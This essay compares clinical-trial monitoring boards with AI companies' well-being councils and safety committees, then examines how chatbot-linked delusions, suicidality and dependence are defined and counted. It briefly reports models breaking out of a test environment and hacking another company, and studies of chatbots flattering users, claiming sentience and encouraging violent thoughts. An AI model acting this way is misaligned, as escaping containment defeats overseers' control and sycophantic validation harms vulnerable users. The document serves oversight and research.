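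Other boards have been right to wait. In HERS, a trial of hormone therapy in women with heart disease, the treated group had 1.8 times the risk of coronary heart disease after one year. By four years, the two groups were level. In ISIS-1, which tested the drug atenolol after heart attacks, early results showed more deaths on the drug, with a z-score of about 2. If the board had stopped the trial at the usual threshold of 1.96, doctors might have abandoned a drug that saves lives. The board let the trial continue, and the final results from 16,000 patients showed 15% fewer deaths on atenolol.

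A board can also recommend a smaller step than stopping, such as a lower dose, a temporary pause or a new warning to participants. In PACK, a trial of the drug ketanserin in people with poor circulation in their legs, the excess deaths occurred among patients who also took diuretics that lower potassium. Among them, 35 died on ketanserin and 15 on placebo. The board ended the trial for those patients and let the others continue. DeMets and colleagues would allow ending a trial for only one subgroup in exceptional circumstances alone, because anyone who checks enough subgroups will find an alarming one by chance.

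Boards may also recommend stopping a trial for futility, meaning that it is unlikely to show anything useful. To judge this, they often calculate conditional power, the probability that the trial will end with a significant result given the data so far and an assumption about the rest. Ellenberg and Shaw imagine a trial of 154 patients designed to show that a drug doubles survival from 25% to 50%. A quarter of the way through, 4 of 19 patients on the new drug have survived, against 5 of 20 on the old one. If the new drug does double survival, the trial still has a 63% chance of a significant result. With a similar result at the halfway point, the chance falls to 17%, and a board might reasonably recommend stopping. Common cut-offs are between 10% and 20%.

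This calculation is only as reliable as its data. LUME-Lung 2, a lung cancer trial, stopped early for futility after its board saw a conditional power of about 10%. The interim figures relied on the trial doctors' judgements about whether each patient's cancer had grown. After a central committee reviewed the cases and researchers added further follow-up, the results showed that the drug had a significant benefit. Chatbot monitors would have more trouble getting reliable data, because it is harder to judge whether a user has become more delusional than whether a tumour has grown.

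For these reasons, statisticians treat boundaries as guidelines. *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, 2006) collects 29 case histories and concludes that no single rule could replace a committee's judgement. Boundaries still constrain that judgement, because a board that wants to stop below the threshold or continue above it has to explain why. Others can later compare its reasons with the plan the board accepted before seeing any results.

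### The board recommends and the sponsor decides

A trial board can recommend stopping a trial, but the FDA's 2024 draft guidance leaves the final decision to the sponsor. The board gives its advice to the sponsor or the steering committee, and either may question it. The FDA wants the sponsor to consult the agency before making an unplanned change prompted by interim data, unless patients are in immediate danger.

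Because a board's advice is usually confidential, it is hard to establish how often sponsors refuse it. The stops in the tamoxifen trial, CAST and the Women's Health Initiative are well documented, and in each case the people in charge agreed to stop. But all three were funded by US government institutes, which have no drug to sell, so they provide little evidence about what a company would do with a product worth billions.

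A company that receives a warning from its board does have several reasons to take it seriously. In the United States, some of them are legal:

- **Reporting.** The sponsor must investigate a board's safety recommendation to see whether it has to report the underlying events (21 CFR 312.32). If it concludes that there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused serious and unexpected harm, it must tell the FDA and the trial's doctors within 15 days, or tell the FDA within seven if the harm was fatal or life-threatening.
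- **Ending the trial.** A sponsor that determines that its drug poses an "unreasonable and significant risk" to participants must discontinue the trials that create the risk (21 CFR 312.56). It has at most five working days after deciding that a trial should end.
- **Clinical holds.** The FDA can order a sponsor to suspend a trial (21 CFR 312.42). The sponsor may not recruit new patients, and those already in the trial should come off the drug unless the FDA allows them to continue for their own safety.
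- **Ethics committees.** The committees that approve research at hospitals can suspend or withdraw their approval if patients come to unexpected serious harm.

The duties to report harm and to end a dangerous trial share a weakness, since both depend on the sponsor's own conclusion. A company that disagrees with its board may sincerely conclude that the drug did not cause the deaths, or that the risk is reasonable. The FDA can impose a clinical hold, and an ethics committee can act, without the company's agreement. But both need information, and neither normally sees unblinded interim data. The FDA's draft therefore asks sponsors, in a nonbinding request, to tell the agency about every safety-related recommendation from a board, even if the events were not serious enough to trigger the reporting rule.

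The board's advice also makes it harder for a company to plead ignorance. If patients later sue, their lawyers may be able to show that the company carried on after independent experts recommended a stop. Regulators who later read the board's records may doubt the company's judgement about everything else. But a board can also make it easier for a company to stop. Colton lists this as an advantage to the sponsor, saying the board can play the "hatchet man" and support managers who have to end a project that colleagues have worked on for years.

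A board's letter has force largely because a regulator might read it and can suspend the trial. A company that needed no approval for its product could more easily ignore the same letter.

### AstraZeneca: a dispute that became public

In March 2021, the board monitoring AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine trial took its complaint beyond the company. The trial involved 32,000 people in the United States, Chile and Peru. The US National Institutes of Health, rather than AstraZeneca, had appointed the board's 11 members to monitor all the major COVID-19 vaccines that had federal support.

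The Washington Post obtained the board's letter and described the dispute in a story republished as The Nation Thailand's *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* (2021). In data up to February 17, the board first saw an efficacy of 79%, meaning 79% fewer symptomatic cases among vaccinated people. It considered the figure "unstable" because many possible cases still needed review. With data up to March 16, efficacy was 75%. The board advised releasing those results to the company, but urged the company to resolve 33 possible or probable cases, which could have lowered the figure to 69%.

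On March 22, AstraZeneca's *AZD1222 US Phase III trial met primary efficacy endpoint in preventing COVID-19* (2021) reported 79% efficacy. Late that day the board wrote to the company and federal officials, accusing AstraZeneca of choosing the most favourable data instead of the most recent and complete.

The board did not go to the press. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, one of the agencies that received its complaint, made the concern public in what WKAR's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Trial Data Questioned By Safety Board* (2021) called an unusual post-midnight statement. The statement, reproduced in American Pharmaceutical Review's *NIH Releases Statement on AstraZeneca Vaccine*, urged the company to work with the board and publish up-to-date figures as quickly as possible. The full letter then leaked, showing how angry the board was.

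AstraZeneca promised a fuller analysis within 48 hours. Its *AZD1222 US Phase III Primary Analysis Confirms Safety and Efficacy* (2021) put efficacy at 76%. The University of Oxford (2021), which had developed the vaccine with the company, said this was consistent with the earlier result.

The board had good reason to object to how AstraZeneca presented its results, even though the vaccine worked. When the company announced 79% efficacy, dozens of cases were still unresolved, and the figure might have turned out to be ten points lower. In the company's defense, the 79% came from an interim analysis planned in advance, and the final figure was 76%, slightly above the range in the board's letter.

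It is less clear whether the public row did more good than harm. Adrian Hill, one of the Oxford scientists behind the vaccine, called the board's behaviour "extraordinary". Anthony Fauci, who directed the institute that published the statement, thought the vaccine was probably very good and that the episode would only "cloud the picture". Fortune (2021) called the episode one of a series of missteps that had severely eroded confidence in a vaccine much of the world depended on. Angela Rasmussen, a virologist at Georgetown University, blamed the company entirely, but she too worried that people might refuse COVID-19 vaccines as a result.

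Such disputes are rare, at least in public. Stephen Evans, a drug-safety specialist at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, said boards sometimes disagree with investigators about results, but usually in private. David DeMets, who had served on boards for nearly half a century, called it "very uncommon" for one to challenge a news release. The AstraZeneca board had no power to correct the announcement. It obtained updated figures within days because it could also write to federal agencies, and one of them was willing to make the complaint public.

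## What can the advisory councils at AI companies see and do?

AI companies also ask outside experts about harm to users, though on looser terms than drug companies do. OpenAI, for example, introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025. The council's members can comment on OpenAI's plans, but OpenAI has not said whether they see any data on what happens to ChatGPT's users. It has also not promised to follow their advice or to explain why when it doesn't.

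### OpenAI's council

OpenAI picked the members of its well-being council itself. In September, the company said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it had begun convening specialists in youth development, mental health and human-computer interaction earlier that year. It consulted many of them informally at first, then looked for more people in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction when it made the council official. It announced the members on October 14 in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025).

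There were eight at the start. By June 2026 OpenAI's website listed six, without Sara Johansen and Andrew Przybylski, and did not explain the change. The remaining six have mostly studied technology and mental health:

- David Bickham, of Boston Children's Hospital, studies how social media affects young people.
- Mathilde Cerioli is chief scientific officer of everyone.AI, a nonprofit concerned with children and AI.
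- Munmun De Choudhury, of Georgia Tech, uses computational methods to study online technology and mental health.
- Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychologist at Hunter College, creates digital games for mental health and co-founded the company Arcade Therapeutics.
- David Mohr, of Northwestern University, studies how technology can help prevent and treat depression and anxiety.
- Robert Ross began his career as a paediatrician and later ran the California Endowment, a health foundation.

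These are sensible people to ask about a chatbot that teenagers use. At least one of them, De Choudhury, could presumably analyse data on its users if OpenAI supplied it. Some have outside interests that a drug company would have to examine before appointing them to a trial board, such as a stake in a business that might compete with the sponsor or want to work with it. Such ties are common among experts and need not bias anyone. But OpenAI has not published conflict-of-interest rules for the council or said whether it pays the members.

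The council first met in person the week before the announcement, to review OpenAI's current work and meet the teams it would advise. The company promised regular check-ins and meetings on questions such as how a chatbot should behave in sensitive situations. It also wanted help defining and measuring well-being, setting priorities and designing safeguards.

OpenAI's main example of the members' influence is its parental controls, which can notify parents when ChatGPT detects that their teenager may be in acute distress. Individual members helped the company decide which controls to build first and how to notify parents. They also helped shape the tone of the messages, which OpenAI wanted to be caring and respectful to both the teenager and the family.

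To find out whether the notifications work, someone would need to know how many OpenAI sends, how many concern a teenager who is really in danger, and what happens at home afterwards. A message might get a suicidal 15-year-old to a doctor or teach them to hide their distress. OpenAI has not said whether the council receives such figures. If it does, some members will be judging a safeguard they helped to design, which is the kind of conflict the Greenberg report's advisers wanted to avoid.

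OpenAI has the final say over its decisions. It said in September 2025 that it "remains accountable for the choices we make", and repeated the point when it introduced the council's members. A drug company also has the final say over its trial, though its board works under a charter and bases its advice on confidential results.

### The Global Physician Network

OpenAI gets more of its clinical help from a much larger group, the Global Physician Network. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI reported that the network had nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, who between them had practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them had recently helped with research on mental health. They wrote model answers to difficult messages, rated the safety of ChatGPT's replies and commented on OpenAI's general approach.

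In one exercise, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to people in serious difficulty. They judged that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than the older GPT-4o, depending on the type of problem. Clinicians can change what ChatGPT writes to a person in crisis, which is more direct influence than most advisers have over a product. OpenAI still uses clinicians in this way. In September 2026 it released a public test of chatbots' replies in realistic conversations, which it had developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026).

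The clinicians' work improves OpenAI's replies, but it cannot show how the people who receive them are doing a month later. OpenAI describes its safety work as a cycle of five steps: define a problem, measure it, check the approach, reduce the risk and measure again. It measures using data from real conversations, and it mentions outside experts at the third step, where they review its definitions and policies. By that description, the clinicians help decide what counts as a bad reply, and the company's staff count how often they occur among real users. In a clinical trial, the monitoring board would see those counts too.

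### The "adult mode" dispute

The council's best-known disagreement with OpenAI concerned a plan to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced the plan on X in October 2025, hours after OpenAI had introduced the council. He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. When critics objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". Fortune (2025) reported that he compared the plan to the film industry's R rating, which restricts what children can watch but not what adults can.

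OpenAI first planned to launch the feature in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In January it briefed the council on its progress, and every member present reportedly opposed the plan. They argued that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". It is unclear how formal the objection was. The Decoder describes a unanimous vote, while Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* mentions only a unanimous warning from the eight members. OpenAI had already told them it intended to go ahead.

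The members' fear about minors had some basis. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from their behaviour, and at one point its system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. Around 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week, so that error rate would have given some 12 million of them access. The company told the Journal that its system performed as well as others in the industry and that none could be perfect.

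Some employees had misgivings too, about compulsive use, increasingly extreme content and users neglecting real relationships. Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, raised concerns about the plan and lost her job soon afterwards. OpenAI said the two were unrelated and cited an allegation of discrimination, which she called "absolutely false", according to TechRadar. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But employees depend on the company for their income, so there is good reason to also have critics who don't.

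In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to concentrate on work that mattered to more users. "We still believe in the principle of treating adults like adults," it told the Journal in a statement Futurism quoted, but it said "getting the experience right" would take longer.

Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The company wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. It already had several reasons to stop. Engineers who trained models on sexual material found that the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Some investors wondered why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively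 small upside". The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that people inside the company had discussed scrapping the project. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

One can read this as a success for the council. All its members opposed the feature, and eight months later OpenAI had not released it. The research the company says it needs is partly about emotional attachment, one of the council's two main worries. The council's warning may also have helped employees who agreed with it argue against the feature, and it probably worried investors once newspapers reported it.

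But the order of events suggests that the council was not the main reason OpenAI dropped the feature. OpenAI told the members in advance that their objections would not stop the launch, and it kept working on the feature for about two months after hearing them. It gave up only when the product had also proved technically difficult and investors had lost interest. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) lists the concerns of staff and investors but does not mention the council. OpenAI was also dropping other side projects that week, including its video app, Sora.

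The council probably added to the pressure, but it is hard to see what it could have done if the technology had worked and investors had liked the plan. AstraZeneca's trial board could take its complaint to federal agencies, but OpenAI has not described a similar route for its council. The public learned of the council's January objection from a newspaper two months later.

The dispute also concerned a feature that nobody was using yet, so the members could object from general knowledge about attachment, teenagers and suicide. They would need much more information from OpenAI to notice that a feature already in use was slowly making some people worse.

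### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI has one body that can stop it from releasing a model, the Safety and Security Committee. It became an independent committee of OpenAI's board in September 2024, with four members, including its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), executives brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and it can delay a release until they have addressed its concerns. It also receives reports on how models perform after release.

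The attorneys general of California and Delaware strengthened the committee's position in October 2025, when they made its powers a condition of letting OpenAI reorganise its business to raise money more easily. The committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, and it can require safety measures, including halting a release. Kolter told the Associated Press that its work covers "the impact to people's mental health", along with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But he would not say whether the committee had ever held up a model, because its proceedings are confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

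The public learned of the committee's requests for delays when Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman in May 2026. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its questions had also held up other releases, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers critical of OpenAI's restructuring, calls this encouraging but points out that OpenAI has not revealed when or why the delays occurred. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether either delay was related to users' mental health.

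On paper, the committee has more power than a trial board, which can only recommend a stop, but it is much less independent of the company. When Not For Private Gain published its report in September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the board of the company that the committee oversees. A drug company's directors could not serve on its trial board. The agreements with the attorneys general are meant to limit this problem by requiring the company's directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests in safety and security decisions. The agreements also called for a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, to be in place by late October 2026.

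The committee also depends on the company for information. The executives who want to release a model brief the committee on whether it is safe, whereas a trial board ideally gets its report from a statistician independent of the sponsor. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff to check the executives' briefings.

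It isn't clear that the committee could have blocked adult mode. OpenAI has not published the text of the committee's approval right or said how it defines "safety and security". Erotica might count as a safety matter because of the risk to vulnerable users, or as an ordinary product decision. The same uncertainty applies to a model that passes its tests but is found months later to encourage delusions.

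The committee also has to deal with emergencies, which may leave it little time for a gradual psychological harm such as rising loneliness. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and said the committee would oversee the investigation. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the committee that September. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he was worried about humans losing control of AI in the very near term. Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

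### Other companies

OpenAI's arrangements are a poor guide to how Anthropic, Google, Meta or Character.AI take advice on users' well-being, since each company can set its own terms. A broader comparison exists for catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

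The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The researchers found independent oversight "largely absent". Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the policies often left it unclear who could make or veto a final decision. These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, so some may do better or worse in practice.

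The policies don't cover loneliness or delusions, but it would be surprising if a company handled those better than catastrophic risks, because governments have pressed companies much harder to write down their plans for catastrophes. More hopefully, the study found that a company that copied the best practice among its competitors on every point of governance would have scored 75%, against a median of 20%. Most of what the researchers wanted therefore already exists at one AI company or another.

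### What councils do well

A council can improve a product before anyone is hurt. OpenAI's advisers, for example, could change the wording of a message to parents before any parent received it. A trial board normally sees results only after patients have started taking the drug.

Councils can also work quickly, and for many design questions a prompt, well-informed opinion is more useful than a careful analysis months later. OpenAI said in early September 2025 that parental controls would arrive within a month, and by mid-October it could describe how council members' comments had shaped them. A board that had to agree on a charter and wait for a statistician's report could not have helped in that time.

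Privacy makes it easier to be frank. A psychologist might hesitate to use the phrase "sexy suicide coach" in a public report, and a company might show its unfinished plans only to people it trusts to keep them confidential. Trial boards also meet in closed sessions, but regulators can read the minutes afterwards. If OpenAI's council keeps minutes, the company has not said who may see them.

Councils would keep these strengths if companies shared data with the experts and wrote down the rules. A company could keep its council for design advice and have separate people monitor the results.

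OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) sets out terms for the research groups that assess its models on site, including disclosure of conflicts of interest and rules on publication. OpenAI has released nothing as detailed about the council. The table below compares the council with a typical trial board. "Not disclosed" means that OpenAI has not made an arrangement public, though a private one may exist.

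| Feature | OpenAI's well-being council | Trial monitoring board |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | OpenAI chooses the members | The sponsor usually chooses them, sometimes through a steering committee |
| Pay | Not disclosed | The sponsor covers expenses and often pays a fee |
| Conflicts of interest | Not disclosed | The sponsor checks for financial and intellectual conflicts; regulators advise against other financial ties to the sponsor |
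| Charter | Not disclosed | Written, and agreed before anyone analyses interim data |
| Routine data | Not disclosed | Regular confidential reports comparing the treatment groups |
| Own analyst | Not disclosed | At least one member is a statistician; another statistician prepares the reports |
| Triggers for review | Regular check-ins and recurring meetings; any other triggers not disclosed | Scheduled reviews, stopping boundaries and extra meetings when the board is worried |
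| Power to recommend a stop | Members can object, as they reportedly did to adult mode; any formal power not disclosed | Yes, but the sponsor decides |
| Company's duty to answer | Not disclosed | US sponsors must investigate a safety recommendation to see whether they have to report the underlying events |
| Publication | Not disclosed; the press revealed the adult mode objection | Advice is usually confidential, but regulators can obtain the records after the trial |

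## What counts as a psychological adverse event, and what has been counted?

Even with access to every ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI's council would have to decide what to look for. Drug trials have written criteria for outcomes such as heart attacks, but no agreed criteria exist for delusions, dependence or suicidal crises linked to chatbots. Researchers and companies have still published counts, which range from a few dozen cases to more than a million users.

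### What a case definition has to settle

A case definition is the set of criteria for counting a report or conversation as an instance of a given harm. For a chatbot, it should cover the event, its severity, its timing relative to use, the product and model version, and how likely it is that the chatbot contributed.

Suppose a man who talks to a chatbot every night comes to believe that it is conscious and has chosen him for a mission. If an adverse event is defined as a hospital admission for psychosis, a monitor can check cases against medical records, but will miss him if he loses his job and his marriage without ever seeing a doctor. If a worried relative's report is enough, the monitor will find him, but will also count some people who merely hold odd opinions. Outbreak investigators often count both kinds of case, labelling each "confirmed", "probable" or "suspected" depending on the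 evidence. A chatbot monitor could treat suspected cases as an early warning and rely on confirmed ones for firmer conclusions.

Severity needs its own scale, because the same kind of event can be mild or disastrous. Emotional dependence, for example, might lead to a few wasted evenings or the end of a marriage.

The timing of an adverse event is harder to define for a chatbot than for a pill that causes a rash the next day. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), an article by the King's College London researcher Hamilton Morrin and others, describes users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. Counting only events within a day of a conversation could miss much of this drift, while counting events within a year would include almost every mental illness that began among regular users.

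The model version matters because a company can change a chatbot's behaviour without changing its name. In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, found that most of the harms reported to a support group had begun between April and September 2025. They could not tell whether either change was responsible, and growing use of chatbots might also explain the timing. On its form for relatives, the group asked which platform the person had used but not which version.

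A definition also needs to allow for several causes. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Drug use had brought on the episode, but a chatbot appeared to have confirmed his delusions and contradicted medical advice. A form that recorded only whether the chatbot was to blame would describe his case poorly. Drug safety assessors grade how likely it is that a drug caused an event, using terms such as "probable", "possible" and "unlikely". Each grade is one assessor's opinion about one person, but a chatbot monitor could use the same terms to grade separately whether a chatbot started an illness and whether it made the illness worse. In this case the chatbot seems unlikely to have started the episode but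 may well have made it worse.

### How drug trials standardised suicidality

Drug regulators faced a similar problem in the early 2000s, when they wanted to know whether antidepressants made some children suicidal. Companies had already run trials, but their descriptions of what happened to the children were inconsistent. Some suicidal behaviour was recorded under vague labels such as "emotional lability".

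The FDA asked researchers at Columbia University to classify the events again. Kelly Posner and colleagues described their method, the Columbia Classification Algorithm of Suicide Assessment (C-CASA), in 2007. Three experts from a group of nine reviewed each of 427 events from 25 trials, without knowing which children had taken the drug. Their categories separated suicide, suicide attempts, preparations for an attempt and suicidal thoughts from self-injury without any wish to die, accidents, and events with too little information to classify. An act counted as an attempt only if the person had at least some intent to die.

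The experts found 26 possibly suicidal events that the companies had missed and rejected 12 that the companies had called suicidal. They also counted only about half as many suicide attempts as the companies had. Using the new classifications, the FDA found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of children on antidepressants and 2% of those on placebo. No child in the trials died by suicide. In 2004 the agency ordered the drugs to carry its most prominent type of warning.

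C-CASA could classify only events that someone had written down, so it missed suicidal thoughts that went unrecorded because nobody had asked about them. The Columbia team therefore developed the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a set of interview questions. The interviewer asks whether the person has wished to be dead, and then whether they have thought about suicide, considered a method, intended to act or made a specific plan. Other questions cover actual attempts, attempts that the person or someone else stopped, and preparations for an attempt. In 2012 draft guidance, the FDA recommended asking patients such questions during trials of psychiatric drugs instead of waiting for them to volunteer the information.

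A chatbot monitor could use much of this. It could have experts classify cases without knowing which model each person had used, and distinguish passing thoughts of death from an immediate plan for suicide. But a monitor reading old conversations cannot ask follow-up questions. "I can't do this anymore" might refer to living or to a frustrating task, and the user may have ended the conversation without clarifying.

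Delusions are even harder to classify from written accounts. Two of Morrin and colleagues' raters independently judged each case in the support group's reports. Their agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 1 for death by suicide, 0.77 for suicidal thoughts, 0.52 for delusions and only 0.35 for whether someone was having a first mental illness. That last judgment is crucial for determining whether chatbots make healthy people ill or mostly affect people who are already unwell.

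### "Digital adverse events" and "AI psychosis"

*Digital Adverse Events* proposes a single category for all these harms. It defines a digital adverse event as an unintended bad outcome that a person experiences in connection with using a digital system, especially a chatbot. The outcome may involve thinking, emotions, behaviour, relationships or mental illness. As in a drug trial, it counts as an adverse event whether or not the product caused it.

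The proposal classifies each event by what the person experienced, the presumed mechanism, the event's severity, the user's vulnerability, and the system features involved. It calls finding and studying these events "digital psychopathovigilance", by analogy with pharmacovigilance. The classification's breadth is useful because it covers emotional dependence and social withdrawal as well as psychosis. Recording a presumed mechanism is riskier. If assessors merely assume that flattery caused each delusion, their count of flattery-induced delusions won't show how often flattery causes delusions.

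The narrower label "AI psychosis" is more disputed. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) considers whether it should become a diagnosis. Recognition could prompt doctors to ask new patients about chatbots, as the World Health Organization's 2018 recognition of gaming disorder drew attention to problem gaming. Shared criteria would also help researchers study the same condition, help regulators record cases, and put pressure on companies. People have long had delusions about technology, but the paper argues that these cases seem new in one respect, because a chatbot, unlike a radio, can discuss a delusion with the user and help develop it.

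They also give reasons for caution. Most of the evidence is still anecdotal, and doctors can already record chatbot use as a trigger for an existing diagnosis. The name implies a cause that nobody has established, may stigmatise people, and draws attention away from other harms. It is also imprecise, since most reported cases involve delusions and few involve hallucinations. Some researchers prefer "AI-associated delusions".

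For monitoring, the case against a new diagnosis looks stronger. Doctors could record an ordinary diagnosis and, separately, how the patient had been using a chatbot. Researchers could then look for a link between the two. If doctors had to decide that a chatbot was responsible before using the new diagnosis, the number of cases could not be used to test whether they were right.

### Counting signs in conversations

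The largest published count comes from OpenAI, which can search conversations across ChatGPT. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so Au Yeung and colleagues put the first two groups at roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The same calculation gives about 1.2 million for the third. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some users more than once.

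OpenAI also published shares of messages, which are much smaller than the shares of users because even someone in crisis sends many ordinary messages. The criteria for suicide also differ, since the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages, 0.05%, also includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs.

Because these events are rare, small detection errors can change the estimates a lot. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. Its announcement did not include error rates, and very different numbers of ill users could produce the same 0.07%. If 160,000 of the 800 million users had psychosis or mania, a classifier that found all of them but wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else would flag about 560,000 people, most of them well. If 800,000 users were ill, a classifier that found 60% of them and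 wrongly flagged 0.01% of the rest would also flag about 560,000, most of them ill.

Even a perfect classifier would count people who showed signs of illness, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to the illness. A woman in a manic episode who asks ChatGPT to help her plan six businesses would count even if its replies persuaded her to call her doctor. OpenAI said that its estimates might change materially as it improved its definitions and methods, so a later figure could rise or fall without any change in users' health.

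A much smaller study, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), examined conversations between chatbots and 19 people they had reportedly harmed. Some conversations came directly from users and others through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them. The logs contained 391,562 messages, so the researchers had a Gemini model label each one using a set of 28 codes. When they checked 560 of the labels, the model agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with one another.

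Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in about a third of cases.

This is direct evidence that chatbots sometimes write dangerous things to real people, including one who died by suicide while messaging. But it can't show how often that happens, because the researchers left out logs that showed no signs of delusion, were not in English, or were hard to process. They also had no comparison group of users who stayed well, so it is unclear whether sycophancy in 80% of messages is specific to these conversations or typical of how the same chatbots talk to everyone.

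### Counting people who came to harm

The Human Line Project also collected the reports that Morrin and colleagues studied. It received 237 responses through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates, empty forms and those with too little detail, the researchers had 185 reports, 95 from affected people and 90 from relatives, partners and others who knew someone affected. Raters found delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. A third of the 185 reports described a relationship breaking down, about one in six described a lost job, and four reports described a death by suicide.

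The accounts are valuable because they describe what happened to people outside the conversation, which chat logs cannot show. But they come from people who found a support group for AI harm and decided to write to it, and people who had been helped by a chatbot would have had no reason to do so. The researchers could not confirm anyone's diagnosis.

The form may also have influenced the results, because people are more likely to mention something when they are asked about it. The questions for relatives included whether the person had withdrawn from real relationships and whether they had called the AI conscious or alive. Isolation was the most common of the outcomes the researchers highlighted, and the share of relatives who reported it was 54 percentage points higher than the share of affected people who did. Belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme among the delusions. Both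 findings may still be accurate.

The chief executive of the Human Line Project co-authored the study, and two of the researchers received OpenAI funding for other work. The King's College team coded the data independently of the support group. They describe the results as a preliminary search for safety signals, which seems right.

Searches of medical records don't depend on who fills in a form. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of more than 10 million notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region, written between September 2022 and June 2025. Researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found them in only 181 notes, on 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes and agreed that those of 38 patients were compatible with harm from a chatbot. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal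 thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five).

The study defined possible harm broadly enough to include asking a chatbot about suicide methods, whatever it replied. But the search would have missed a note that mentioned only Replika or Gemini. Nobody had systematically asked the patients about chatbots, so a case could appear only if the patient or a clinician raised the subject and the clinician wrote it down. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it.

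The number of such notes rose over time. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, thinks this is partly because staff became more aware of chatbots, and that the study found only "the tip of the iceberg". That is likely, given how the researchers had to search, but the notes can't show how many cases they missed. The notes also described 32 patients using chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as for company or to understand their symptoms. Comparing 32 with 38 would not show whether chatbots do more harm than good, since psychiatric staff have more reason to write down a problem than a pleasant conversation.

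### Counting news stories

Many of the most serious cases first became public through the press. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, found 71 articles about 36 separate cases. They could classify the outcome in 61 of the articles, and in 35 of those it was suicide. Because these outcome figures count articles, a death covered by ten newspapers would count ten times. The researchers also searched for phrases such as "ChatGPT suicide", which would make articles about suicide more likely to turn up.

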